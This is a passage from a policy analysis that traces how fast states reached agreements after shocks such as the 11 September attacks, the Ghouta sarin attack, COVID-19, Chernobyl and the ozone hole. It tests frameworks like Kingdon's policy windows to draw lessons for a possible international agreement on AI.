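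Defenders reply that states accepted this power in the Charter, which does not limit threats to peace to the acts of a single country. Talmon rejects the claim that the Council has replaced ordinary treaty-making, and the Council's powers remain tied to international peace and security. Szasz, who had speculated about such a use of Chapter VII in 1995, thought it could be valuable if used prudently, because treaty-making was too slow for urgent problems. The Council has used it sparingly. Hou (2023) groups its legislative resolutions into only three fields: terrorism, weapons proliferation and migrant smuggling.

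Most governments also accepted it. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the committee, was struck that governments came to its meetings with questions about substance rather than complaints about the Council. But they accepted the rules soon after an atrocity, and the General Assembly had already approved the core of them. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a Council rule on a subject they had never negotiated.

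### The missing definition

Resolution 1373 orders states to punish terrorism without defining it. Rosand explains that the sponsors wanted a text that would pass quickly, and that a definition would have brought into the Council a dispute that was already holding up the General Assembly's work on a comprehensive terrorism convention. Governments disagreed, for example, over how to treat armed struggle against foreign occupation. They still had no comprehensive convention more than two decades later, so waiting for a definition would have meant passing no resolution.

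The lack of a definition of terrorism left each government to decide whom to treat as a terrorist, and made cooperation harder. In November 2002 the committee endorsed the view that states must freeze the assets of suspects whom other states had identified, as well as those on the Council's lists. But definitions and legal safeguards varied, and the IMF notes that governments were often reluctant to share the facts behind their suspicions. In Resolution 1566 of October 2004, three years after ordering states to punish terrorist acts, the Council described the kinds of acts it meant, but did not make that description a binding definition.

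### The people on the lists

Resolution 1373 mentions human rights only in a passage on asylum seekers, although a government could use it to justify freezing someone's bank account or prosecuting an opponent. The Council partly corrected this in January 2003, when its foreign ministers called on states to respect human rights while fighting terrorism.

The best-known legal challenge concerned the older sanctions against the Taliban and al-Qaida. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's regulation as far as it concerned him, because the EU had violated his rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property. The court left the freeze in place for up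 to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

Gordon argues in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* that European rulings of this kind support the charge that the Council had overreached. In Kadi's case, however, the judges reviewed only the EU regulation, not the Council's resolution. European governments were therefore still bound to carry out the Council's order, but the court would not let them do it in the usual way. The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The Council's committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

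The ombudsperson has no role when a government freezes assets on its own initiative under Resolution 1373, so suspects in those cases depend on national courts. In January 2010, in the case of Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others, Britain's Supreme Court quashed the order through which ministers had implemented the resolution. The order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected. The judges held that the resolution did not require such a low standard and that Parliament had not authorised it. Parliament passed emergency legislation within weeks to keep the freezes in force. If the resolution had needed ratification, legislators might have raised such problems in 2001.

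### A slower second use

The Council used the method again on 28 April 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. It requires all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control the materials needed to make these weapons.

President George W. Bush had proposed such a resolution on 23 September 2003, 218 days earlier. The five permanent members first negotiated among themselves for months. The sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting shipments, which China opposed, before the Council held an open debate in April.

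According to records cited by Talmon, states that had said little against Resolution 1373 objected publicly to the new resolution. Pakistan warned against obligations that governments and legislatures "have not freely accepted", especially on matters of national security. Egypt wanted any such measure to last only until states could conclude a treaty. The United States assured governments that the resolution would not force them to adopt treaties they had not joined. China's ambassador said that it filled a gap for now but called for a global treaty in the longer term.

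The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, but states were slower to report under it than under Resolution 1373, even though they had six months to do so, twice as long as before. By April 2006, two years after adoption, 129 of the 191 UN members had reported. Under Resolution 1373, all but three had reported within about 18 months.

The 218 days are counted from a proposal and the 17 days from an attack, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the legal procedure was the same, so Chapter VII alone cannot explain why the Council acted so quickly in 2001. No shock on the scale of 11 September stopped states from objecting in 2004, although bombers had killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid less than seven weeks before the vote. The 2004 rules also affected states' own weapons programmes and industries much more directly.

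### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013

Both resolutions required governments to control other people. Syria is the closest case to fast disarmament because its government gave up weapons of its own.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons. On 14 September, 24 days after the attack, the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a framework for the handover after three days of talks in Geneva. Syria would declare its stockpile within a week, inspectors would be in the country by November, and all the weapons would be gone by mid-2014.

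The same day, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons. The treaty would not bind Syria for another 30 days, but Syria agreed to apply it provisionally. On 27 September, day 37, the treaty's executive body approved a destruction timetable, and hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to follow it.

That resolution bound Syria under Article 25, but the Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII. The Council threatened Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply, and imposing them would require another vote. Russia thus accepted binding disarmament for its ally while keeping its veto over any punishment.

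The first inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, reached Damascus on 1 October, day 41. By 31 October, day 71, the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had made all its declared equipment for producing and loading chemical weapons unusable. The last of about 1,300 declared tonnes of chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, day 306, more than four months behind schedule, partly because convoys had to cross a country at war.

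No other case in this period went from shock to physical disarmament so quickly. The negotiators already had a finished treaty and a trained inspectorate. Assad faced a credible threat of force, and Russia could also put pressure on him. Only one state had to disarm, and it was weak, with a government that hoped to survive by cooperating.

The declaration, however, was incomplete, and OPCW experts began finding gaps in it in 2014. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. That April a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed some 90 people, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. In November Russia blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than his government had declared.

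Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was still a substantial achievement, since neither Assad nor the armed groups fighting him could use them afterwards. Inspectors could confirm within months that the chemicals Syria declared had been destroyed, but after more than a decade they still could not be sure it had declared everything. An AI agreement that relied on declarations would have the same weakness, and a copy of a trained model is much easier to hide than a chemical stockpile.

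### The veto

The permanent members could agree in 2001, 2004 and 2013 largely because they were restraining others. Keeping money and nuclear material from terrorists was in their own interest, and even Russia preferred a disarmed Syria to American air strikes.

A permanent member can veto any Chapter VII measure against itself, including an order to stop an activity it is accused of endangering the world with. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from certain votes on peaceful settlement, not from votes under Chapter VII. Permanent members can also hold up much milder texts. In 2020 the Council took until 1 July to adopt Resolution 2532, which called for a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The General Assembly has no veto, but on such matters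 it can only make recommendations to states.

The United States and China would first have to agree on limits for AI. If the other three permanent members accepted those limits, the Council could quickly extend them to every other country. In 2013, the Council took 13 days to turn the American–Russian framework into an obligation for Syria.

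## Why did COVID-19 bring fast money but a slow treaty?

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the United States and China had no agreement that the Security Council could turn into law, and they disagreed even about what to call the virus. Governments still committed billions of dollars within about three months of WHO declaring an emergency. New rules took much longer, and the most ambitious of them are not yet binding on any country.

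| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 2 April 2020 | 63 | The UN General Assembly calls for solidarity against the virus |
| 15 April 2020 | 76 | The G20 offers to suspend poor countries' debt payments |
| 24 April 2020 | 85 | WHO and its partners launch the ACT-Accelerator |
| 1 July 2020 | 153 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 2532 |
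| 24 February 2021 | 391 | COVAX makes its first vaccine delivery, to Ghana |
| 1 December 2021 | 671 | WHO's members agree to negotiate a pandemic treaty |
| 17 June 2022 | 869 | The World Trade Organization (WTO) relaxes its rules on vaccine patents |
| 1 June 2024 | 1,584 | WHO's members amend the International Health Regulations |
| 20 May 2025 | 1,937 | WHO's members adopt the Pandemic Agreement |
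| 13 November 2026 | 2,479 | A ninth round of talks ends without the annex that states need before they can sign |

### Money came before vaccines

The finance ministers of the G20, a group of major economies, offered to let 73 of the poorest countries postpone debt payments starting in May 2020. By the end of 2021, 48 of them had postponed about $12.9 billion. The creditor governments gave up little, because the borrowers still owed the money. The G20 asked private lenders to do the same, but only one did.

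The ACT-Accelerator was a partnership to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and distribute them fairly. Donors pledged €7.4 billion at a conference on 4 May. Each donor chose its own sum, and the United States' absence did not stop the others. Governments spent far more on their own economies. In late March, the G20's leaders had said they were putting more than $5 trillion into the world economy, about 600 times the amount pledged at the conference.

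COVAX, the accelerator's vaccine scheme, pooled money to buy doses for rich and poor countries. Britain began vaccinating on day 313, which was 78 days before the first COVAX delivery. COVAX aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not reach one billion until January 2022. Richer governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, so they were ahead in the queue. India also held back exports from COVAX's main supplier for about eight months in 2021 while it fought its own epidemic. Governments had paid for COVAX quickly, but they were much less willing to give up doses that their own citizens wanted.

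### Five months to call for a ceasefire

On 23 March 2020, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appealed for a global ceasefire so that medical aid could reach war zones. The Security Council backed him 100 days later, on day 153, with Resolution 2532. By then, WHO had counted more than 500,000 deaths, according to UN News (2020). After Chernobyl, states also took 153 days to adopt the two nuclear conventions.

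Resolution 2532 demanded an end to fighting in the conflicts on the Security Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, with an exemption for operations against designated terrorist groups. Negri points out in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532* that the Council threatened no penalties for ignoring it. Diplomats said all 15 members supported the ceasefire itself, NBC New York reported.

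The members were arguing about the surrounding text. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020), Estonia proposed a press statement on 18 March, and France began trying to broker a draft resolution among the five permanent members around the same time. That effort soon stalled because the United States wanted to link the virus explicitly to China. France eventually got both governments to accept the name "COVID-19", but on 14 April President Donald Trump halted American funding for WHO. American diplomats then refused to let the resolution mention the agency, while China insisted that it should.

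In early May, France and Tunisia, which were drafting the text, proposed the phrase "specialized health agencies" instead. The United States rejected that too, although it offered to withdraw all its other proposed changes, including a call for greater transparency that China opposed. A separate dispute about sanctions was not the main cause of delay.

As a compromise, the Council's resolution says that the Council had "considered" the General Assembly's resolution of 2 April, which acknowledges WHO's crucial role. This kept the agency's name out, as the United States wanted, and let China say that the Council had recognised it indirectly. China welcomed the reference in its statement on the vote. The Assembly, where no state has a veto, had passed its resolution 90 days before the Council passed its own.

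The Council had acted much faster on Ebola in West Africa, adopting Resolution 2177 in 2014, 41 days after WHO declared an emergency. According to Negri, a record 130 states sponsored the resolution, which recognised WHO's leading role. No permanent member was accused of causing the Ebola outbreak, and the United States and China were not fighting over WHO.

The delay may have wasted some early goodwill. Governments and guerrilla groups initially responded well to Guterres's appeal, according to CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade. A month after the resolution, International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that the appeal had failed.

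### SARS and the duty to notify

States already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks, largely because of SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. SARS began infecting people in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and the outbreak was over by July, after 774 deaths.

WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005, 803 days after the SARS alert, and the regulations took effect in June 2007. Members had first asked for a revision in 1995, so SARS sped up work that was already under way.

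Unusually, WHO's constitution makes the regulations binding on every member that does not reject them by a deadline. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by them but not by the Pandemic Agreement.

Under the 2005 rules, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. It must also give a first answer to WHO's questions within 24 hours. WHO can also act on unofficial reports.

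That last power mattered on 31 December 2019, when WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from the city health commission's website and from an online disease-reporting service. They asked China for information on 1 January and received it two days later. Chinese laboratories soon had the virus's genome, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official clearance. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

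The duty to notify only partly worked. WHO learned of COVID-19 about a month after the first known cases, compared with nearly three months for SARS, but the faster detection may be due more to the internet than to the regulations. WHO could not compel China to share details or admit investigators.

WHO then lost time too. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an emergency. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one a week later. An independent panel reviewing the response later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

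Even so, WHO raised the alarm when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. Many governments did little until March 2020, and the panel called February a lost month. Earlier notification would have helped most where governments were ready to act on it.

The 2024 amendments added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They took effect for most members in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. Members had taken more than four years to revise rules they had already accepted in principle.

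### What states would have to give up

The Pandemic Agreement is more ambitious. Its hardest part is a system for exchanging pathogens for medical products, known as pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to make tests and vaccines. Countries where outbreaks begin fear that they will supply the samples and sequences and then be unable to buy the tests and vaccines.

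This dispute is older than COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu because companies were using them to make vaccines that it could not afford. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a sharing scheme, which covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential.

Negotiators have agreed on the outline of a broader system. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Canadian article critical of the treaty, quotes Article 12, under which participating manufacturers would give WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of their production in a pandemic. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of the reserved share at affordable prices. But Article 12 does not specify which companies would have to take part or what their contracts would require.

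Intellectual property caused a similar dispute. On day 246, India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend patents and several other protections for COVID-19 products. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted, arguing that patents encouraged companies to invest and were not the main obstacle to production. By the time WTO members agreed on a much narrower measure, 623 days after the proposal, vaccines were no longer scarce. For five years, the measure let developing countries authorise production of patented vaccines without the owner's consent, but it did not cover tests or treatments.

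The same conflict nearly held up the Pandemic Agreement. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes a final session in April 2025 that ran for more than 24 hours and left only technology transfer unresolved. Some countries wanted a way to compel companies to share manufacturing know-how in a crisis, while others would accept only voluntary sharing. Four days later, negotiators settled this with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed", which in effect kept sharing voluntary.

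Both sides raised the issue of sovereignty. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, claimed that the agreement violated it, and his government forced a vote the day before adoption. The result was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, including Italy, Poland and Russia, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Negotiators could answer such fears without conceding much. Article 22, for example, denies WHO any power to impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates.

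Sovereignty over pathogens was harder to deal with. The resolution adopting the treaty reaffirms that states have "sovereign rights over their own biological resources" (WHO, 2025). That control is poorer countries' main bargaining power against countries with pharmaceutical industries.

The dispute over the virus's origin delayed the Security Council, but its effect on the treaty is less clear. Prevention means controls on farms and the wildlife trade if the virus came from animals, and stricter biosafety if it escaped from a laboratory. Negotiators could write rules for both (which may be harder after an AI incident with no clear cause), and the prevention article was not the last one they settled. But the dispute damaged trust. A WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that it could not rule out either explanation because China had not supplied data the group had requested.

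The American departure came too late to explain the first three years of talks. Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The February 2025 session was the first without American negotiators. Greenup and Morich report that some observers thought their absence, together with funding cuts and a sense of urgency, may have made the remaining delegations more constructive. But the departure weakens the agreement, because the United States has many of the companies whose vaccines and technology other countries want.

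### Where the annex stands in late 2026

The negotiators originally worked on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so a single unresolved article could hold up all the rest. A WHO draft dated 24 May 2024, days before the assembly that was supposed to adopt the treaty, records that principle and the lack of consensus. In 2025 members dropped the principle, adopted the main text and left the PABS details to an annex. But they barred anyone from signing until the annex is ready, so a dispute over PABS can still keep the whole treaty out of force.

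Members missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and extended the talks by a year. They have held nine formal rounds since July 2025. The ninth ended on 13 November with what delegates called significant progress, and three more will follow between January and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

The remaining dispute is largely about enforcement. Richer countries want researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would make it very hard to show which company had used a sequence and therefore owed something in return. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at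 the opening of the September round demanded contracts.

The speed of vaccine design is a good argument for open access. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the genome's publication, without first negotiating a contract. Poorer countries reply that the fast laboratory work did not get them doses.

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a compromise that African countries have proposed. Countries or regional bodies would keep pathogen samples and data. Manufacturers that wanted them would accept the holder's terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Researchers would have to deal with more than one gatekeeper, which could slow them in an emergency.

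Even if members adopt the annex in May 2027, the agreement will need 60 ratifications to enter into force. WHO's earlier treaty, on tobacco control, needed 40 and took effect 21 months after adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would bind its first parties in early 2029, nine years after the emergency declaration.

If another pandemic comes first, the 2025 resolution urges states to follow the agreement voluntarily. That is weaker than provisional application.

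### What states did quickly

During COVID-19, governments quickly closed borders, bought vaccines for their own people and pledged money to the ACT-Accelerator, none of which required everyone's consent. They were slow to agree on sharing things they might need themselves, such as patents, virus samples or vaccine doses.

Suspending debt payments cost creditors a small amount temporarily, and they expected to get their money back. A permanent duty to share vaccines could hurt a government far more in the next crisis, when it might not have enough doses for its own voters.

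The delay over Resolution 2532 is harder to explain, because the measure required almost no money or resources from the Council's members. For the United States and China, however, the wording affected who would be blamed for the pandemic, and either could veto the text. Even a measure that requires no spending can be slow to pass if rivals must concede a point about responsibility.

### Did attention simply run out?

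Another explanation is that the crisis lasted too long. Fear fades, ministers change and experts move on, so a treaty that states could have concluded in 2020 becomes impossible by 2024. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the treaty talks and now co-chairs those on the annex, made part of this argument in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), warning that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who started them. This probably hurts small delegations most. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, said that African countries might have only one or two negotiators where others had 20 to 25.

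The hardest disputes were no easier to settle when people were most afraid, which suggests that exhaustion was not the main cause of the delay. The Security Council was deadlocked in the pandemic's first spring, and the patent proposal met firm resistance the following winter. WHO's members adopted both the amended regulations and the Pandemic Agreement more than a year after Tedros declared the emergency over in May 2023.

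SARS also counts against this explanation. WHO contained that outbreak within four months of its global alert, yet members needed almost two more years to adopt the new regulations.

States also don't seem to have lost interest in the current talks. They have kept sending people to Geneva because the terms matter to them. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations at the September 2026 meeting saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. Delegations there were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

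Attention may have mattered more for when states began negotiating. More than twenty leaders publicly called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, 14 months after the emergency declaration, and WHO's members took another eight months to agree to negotiate one. An earlier start might have saved much of that time. But talks in the spring of 2020 would have taken place at WHO while the United States was refusing to let the Security Council mention the organization.

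## What do the fast agreements have in common?

The size of a crisis is a poor guide to how fast states will respond. In response to Covid-19, governments took under three months to suspend poor countries' debt payments but more than five years to adopt a pandemic treaty. The Cuban missile crisis, the ozone hole, the 2008 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack help to test other explanations.

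### Four more shocks

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The written agreements took longer. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, day 241. On 5 August, day 287, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final talks in Moscow lasted 11 days, but the three governments had been negotiating a test ban since October 1958. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the limited version in August 1962, two months before the crisis.

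The ozone hole was a different kind of shock, because nobody had visibly been hurt. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. States adopted the Montreal Protocol 853 days later, on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. States already had a framework treaty, adopted in Vienna less than two months before the discovery became public. It committed them to cooperate on ozone but didn't require any cuts.

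In the financial crisis, leaders acted sooner but signed no treaty. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Six central banks cut interest rates together on day 23, and G20 leaders held their first summit on days 60 and 61. On 2 April 2009, day 199, they turned an existing forum of regulators into the larger Financial Stability Board. Basel III, which set stricter standards for how much capital banks must hold, followed in December 2010, day 822. The committee that wrote it has no legal power over states, so each country's regulators had to put the standards into national rules.

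WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, who cite an estimate of about $8 billion in damage worldwide. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises, but states did not agree on a treaty. Six weeks after the attack, a UN group of government experts on state behaviour in cyberspace broke up without agreeing on a report.

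### The cases compared

The table is sorted by the number of days from the shock to adoption. It leaves out Resolution 1540, which followed a proposal rather than a shock.

| Shock | Instrument | First joint act | Adoption | In force | Earlier draft? | Existing body? | Did a great power give up something it valued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | Resolution 1373 | 1 | 17 | 17 | Yes, a 1999 treaty | Security Council | No |
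| Ghouta sarin attack, 2013 | Resolution 2118 and a disarmament timetable | 24 | 37 | 37 | Yes, a 1993 treaty | OPCW and Security Council | No, but Syria did |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two accident conventions | 9 | 153 | 184 and 306 | Yes, guidelines | IAEA | Very little |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Resolution 2532 | 56 | 153 | 153 | No | Security Council | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Action plan | 34 | 195 | Not binding | Partly | IAEA | No |
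| Lehman's failure, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | 61 | 199 | Not binding | Partly | Financial Stability Forum | Some influence |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 6 | 241 | 241 | Proposals only | Geneva disarmament talks | No |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 6 | 287 | 353 | Yes, from 1962 | Geneva disarmament talks | Yes, tests above ground |
| SARS, 2003 | International Health Regulations | 77 | 803 | 1,556 | Partly | WHO | Some control over news of outbreaks |
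| Lehman's failure, 2008 | Basel III | 61 | 822 | 1,569, through national rules | Partly | Basel Committee | Yes, some bank profits |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 564 | 853 | 1,326 | Partly | UN Environment Programme | Yes, half its CFCs |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 56 | 1,937 | Not yet | No | WHO | Still in dispute |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 9 | 2,974 | 3,834 | Partly | IAEA | Very little |
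| WannaCry, 2017 | None | 221 | – | – | Voluntary norms | UN expert group | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | – | – | – | No | IAEA | No |

Choosing the first joint act takes some judgement, because leaders issue statements about most crises. For Chernobyl, it is the statement that the leaders of seven large economies issued in Tokyo nine days after the explosion, calling for a convention on notification. For the ozone hole, it is the start of formal talks, and for WannaCry, it is the day several governments blamed North Korea.

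Speed is more closely associated with having an earlier draft than with any other factor in the table. The four agreements that started from a nearly complete text took 17, 37, 153 and 287 days. The hotline and the ceasefire resolution had no such text, but they were short and required little of the governments that agreed to them. Every agreement that took more than 300 days had only a partial draft or none.

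An early statement is a poor guide to how quickly agreements will follow. The leaders' statement after Chernobyl came before both the slowest agreement in the table and one of the fastest.

### Kingdon's policy windows

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon offered one explanation of why prepared texts matter. He described policy change as a meeting of three streams. In the first, officials come to see that they have a problem because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the second, specialists work out solutions, often years before politicians want them. The third is politics, which shifts with elections, the public mood and the strength of interest groups. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly. People he called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach their favoured solution to the problem before attention moves on.

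The ozone talks fit this pattern well. The ozone hole made the problem urgent, and the UN Environment Programme had been working on possible rules for years. The politics had also changed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty, even though the American administration generally disliked regulation. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN programme, brokered compromises between governments.

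Kingdon's model explains the slow agreements less well, because several came long after public attention had faded. WHO's members adopted the 2005 health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement well after the emergencies had ended, and regulators finished Basel III more than two years after Lehman failed. A policy window may need to stay open only until governments start negotiating, because officials can then continue without much public interest.

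Kingdon also based the model on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, where a single government can pass a law. A treaty needs favourable politics in several capitals at once. The model is hard to refute, since anyone can explain a failed negotiation by calling the politics unfavourable. To predict anything, an analyst would have to judge the politics before knowing the result.

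### Five conditions

A study of past warning shots, published in a newsletter on AI geopolitics, makes more specific claims. It finds that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement when

- a trusted institution with technical expertise already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political incentives are aligned
- workable solutions are ready.

The newsletter drew these conditions from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, so the other shocks in the table are a fairer test of them.

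An existing institution may be necessary for a fast agreement, but it is not enough. Every case in the table had one, including the two that produced no agreement. WHO had the authority to host talks on a pandemic treaty as soon as it declared the emergency, yet its members took 671 days to start them. The institution for WannaCry, a UN expert group, was especially weak because it could only recommend norms. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the attack led to so little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

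States can also act before they are certain of the cause. They adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Scientists published the decisive measurements afterwards. Negotiators relied on the broader theory that CFCs destroy ozone, which was strong enough to justify a first cut in CFCs. The Security Council passed Resolution 1373 before NATO had determined where the September 11 attacks came from. In both cases governments broadly agreed on what kind of danger they faced. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on whether AI incidents would lead to effective action, makes the related point that people must believe AI caused the event, whether or not it did.

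A clear cause isn't enough for fast agreement either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) contrasts swift action on ozone with action on climate change, which was slow despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. A few companies made CFCs and could switch to other chemicals, whereas almost every part of the world economy used fossil fuels.

Of the conditions, harm across borders fits the new cases least well. The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, and the Ghouta attack killed people inside Syria. The attacks of 11 September killed citizens of many countries but took place in one. In all three cases, governments feared future harm more than damage that had already crossed their borders.

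Of the newsletter's conditions, the availability of solutions is the best supported, especially if a "solution" means an actual text. Political alignment is also plausible, but it is almost part of the outcome, because an agreement is likely by definition if governments' incentives are sufficiently aligned. The newsletter presents its conditions as a rough map that cannot predict what will happen.

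### Chatham House's four factors

Wilkinson and colleagues put more emphasis on what people do after the shock. They list four factors:

- **Framing:** whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or a danger they share.
- **Authority:** whether a few officials or experts can decide quickly and others accept their right to do so.
- **Institutional pathways:** the legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures that turn decisions into action.
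- **Incentives:** whether the main actors have enough reason to keep the reforms going.

Authority helps explain some differences that the newsletter's list doesn't cover. In October 1962 two leaders could settle the missile crisis by letter. In 2008 central bankers and finance ministers already had emergency powers, and other governments mostly accepted their expertise. WHO had plenty of expertise in 2020, but the United States was publicly disputing its authority. Concentrating authority can also leave out many of the people affected. Developing countries had little influence over the new financial rules, even though the 2008 crisis had damaged their economies.

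The speed of an agreement depends on more than the negotiators' authority. The same regulators who responded to Lehman's failure within weeks took more than two years to finish Basel III, because banks in different countries stood to lose different amounts.

The paper also argues that the 2008 response worked because of "symmetric harm", meaning that all the major economies suffered together, with bank failures and frozen credit. That is overstated, because China had no comparable banking collapse and its economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2009, although its exports fell sharply. COVID-19 is a bigger problem for the idea, because it killed people and damaged economies in every major power, yet produced the slowest response in the table apart from the nuclear safety convention. Chernobyl harmed the Soviet Union and its European neighbours far more than the United States or Japan, yet all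 of them supported the notification convention. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the COVID-19 failure to blame, the virus's disputed origin and distrust of experts, which suggests that these matter more than whether everybody suffers equally.

WannaCry doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Wilkinson and colleagues call the response a success at the national level and say the attack helped clarify norms against striking critical infrastructure such as hospitals. But UN experts had written those norms in 2015, two years before the attack. American intelligence had also reportedly developed and lost the exploit that let the program spread so quickly. A serious treaty might have asked states to give up such tools, and the governments best at using them had little wish to do so.

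Shared fears do not always lead to restraint, either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore adds a condition that both other lists lack: the event must turn people against further development of the technology, because it could instead make them want more of it. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban, but it also led the Soviet Union to expand its nuclear forces over the following years so that it would not have to back down again.

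### Are fast agreements shallow?

An agreement is deep if it makes states act very differently than they otherwise would. Most of the fast agreements did not require that of the great powers. The Chernobyl conventions cover warnings and aid, the hotline agreement covers communication, and Resolution 1373 targets terrorists. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks and coordinates regulators, but it cannot give governments orders.

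Deeper rules prompted by the same shocks took longer to agree, as nuclear safety rules did after Chernobyl. After Lehman's failure, states created the Financial Stability Board in 199 days but needed 822 to agree on capital rules that would reduce banks' profits.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is harder to dismiss. Within ten months of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a kind of test that both considered militarily useful, including for very large warheads and for studying how explosions affected missiles and radar. The American military chiefs supported the treaty only on conditions that included a strong programme of underground tests.

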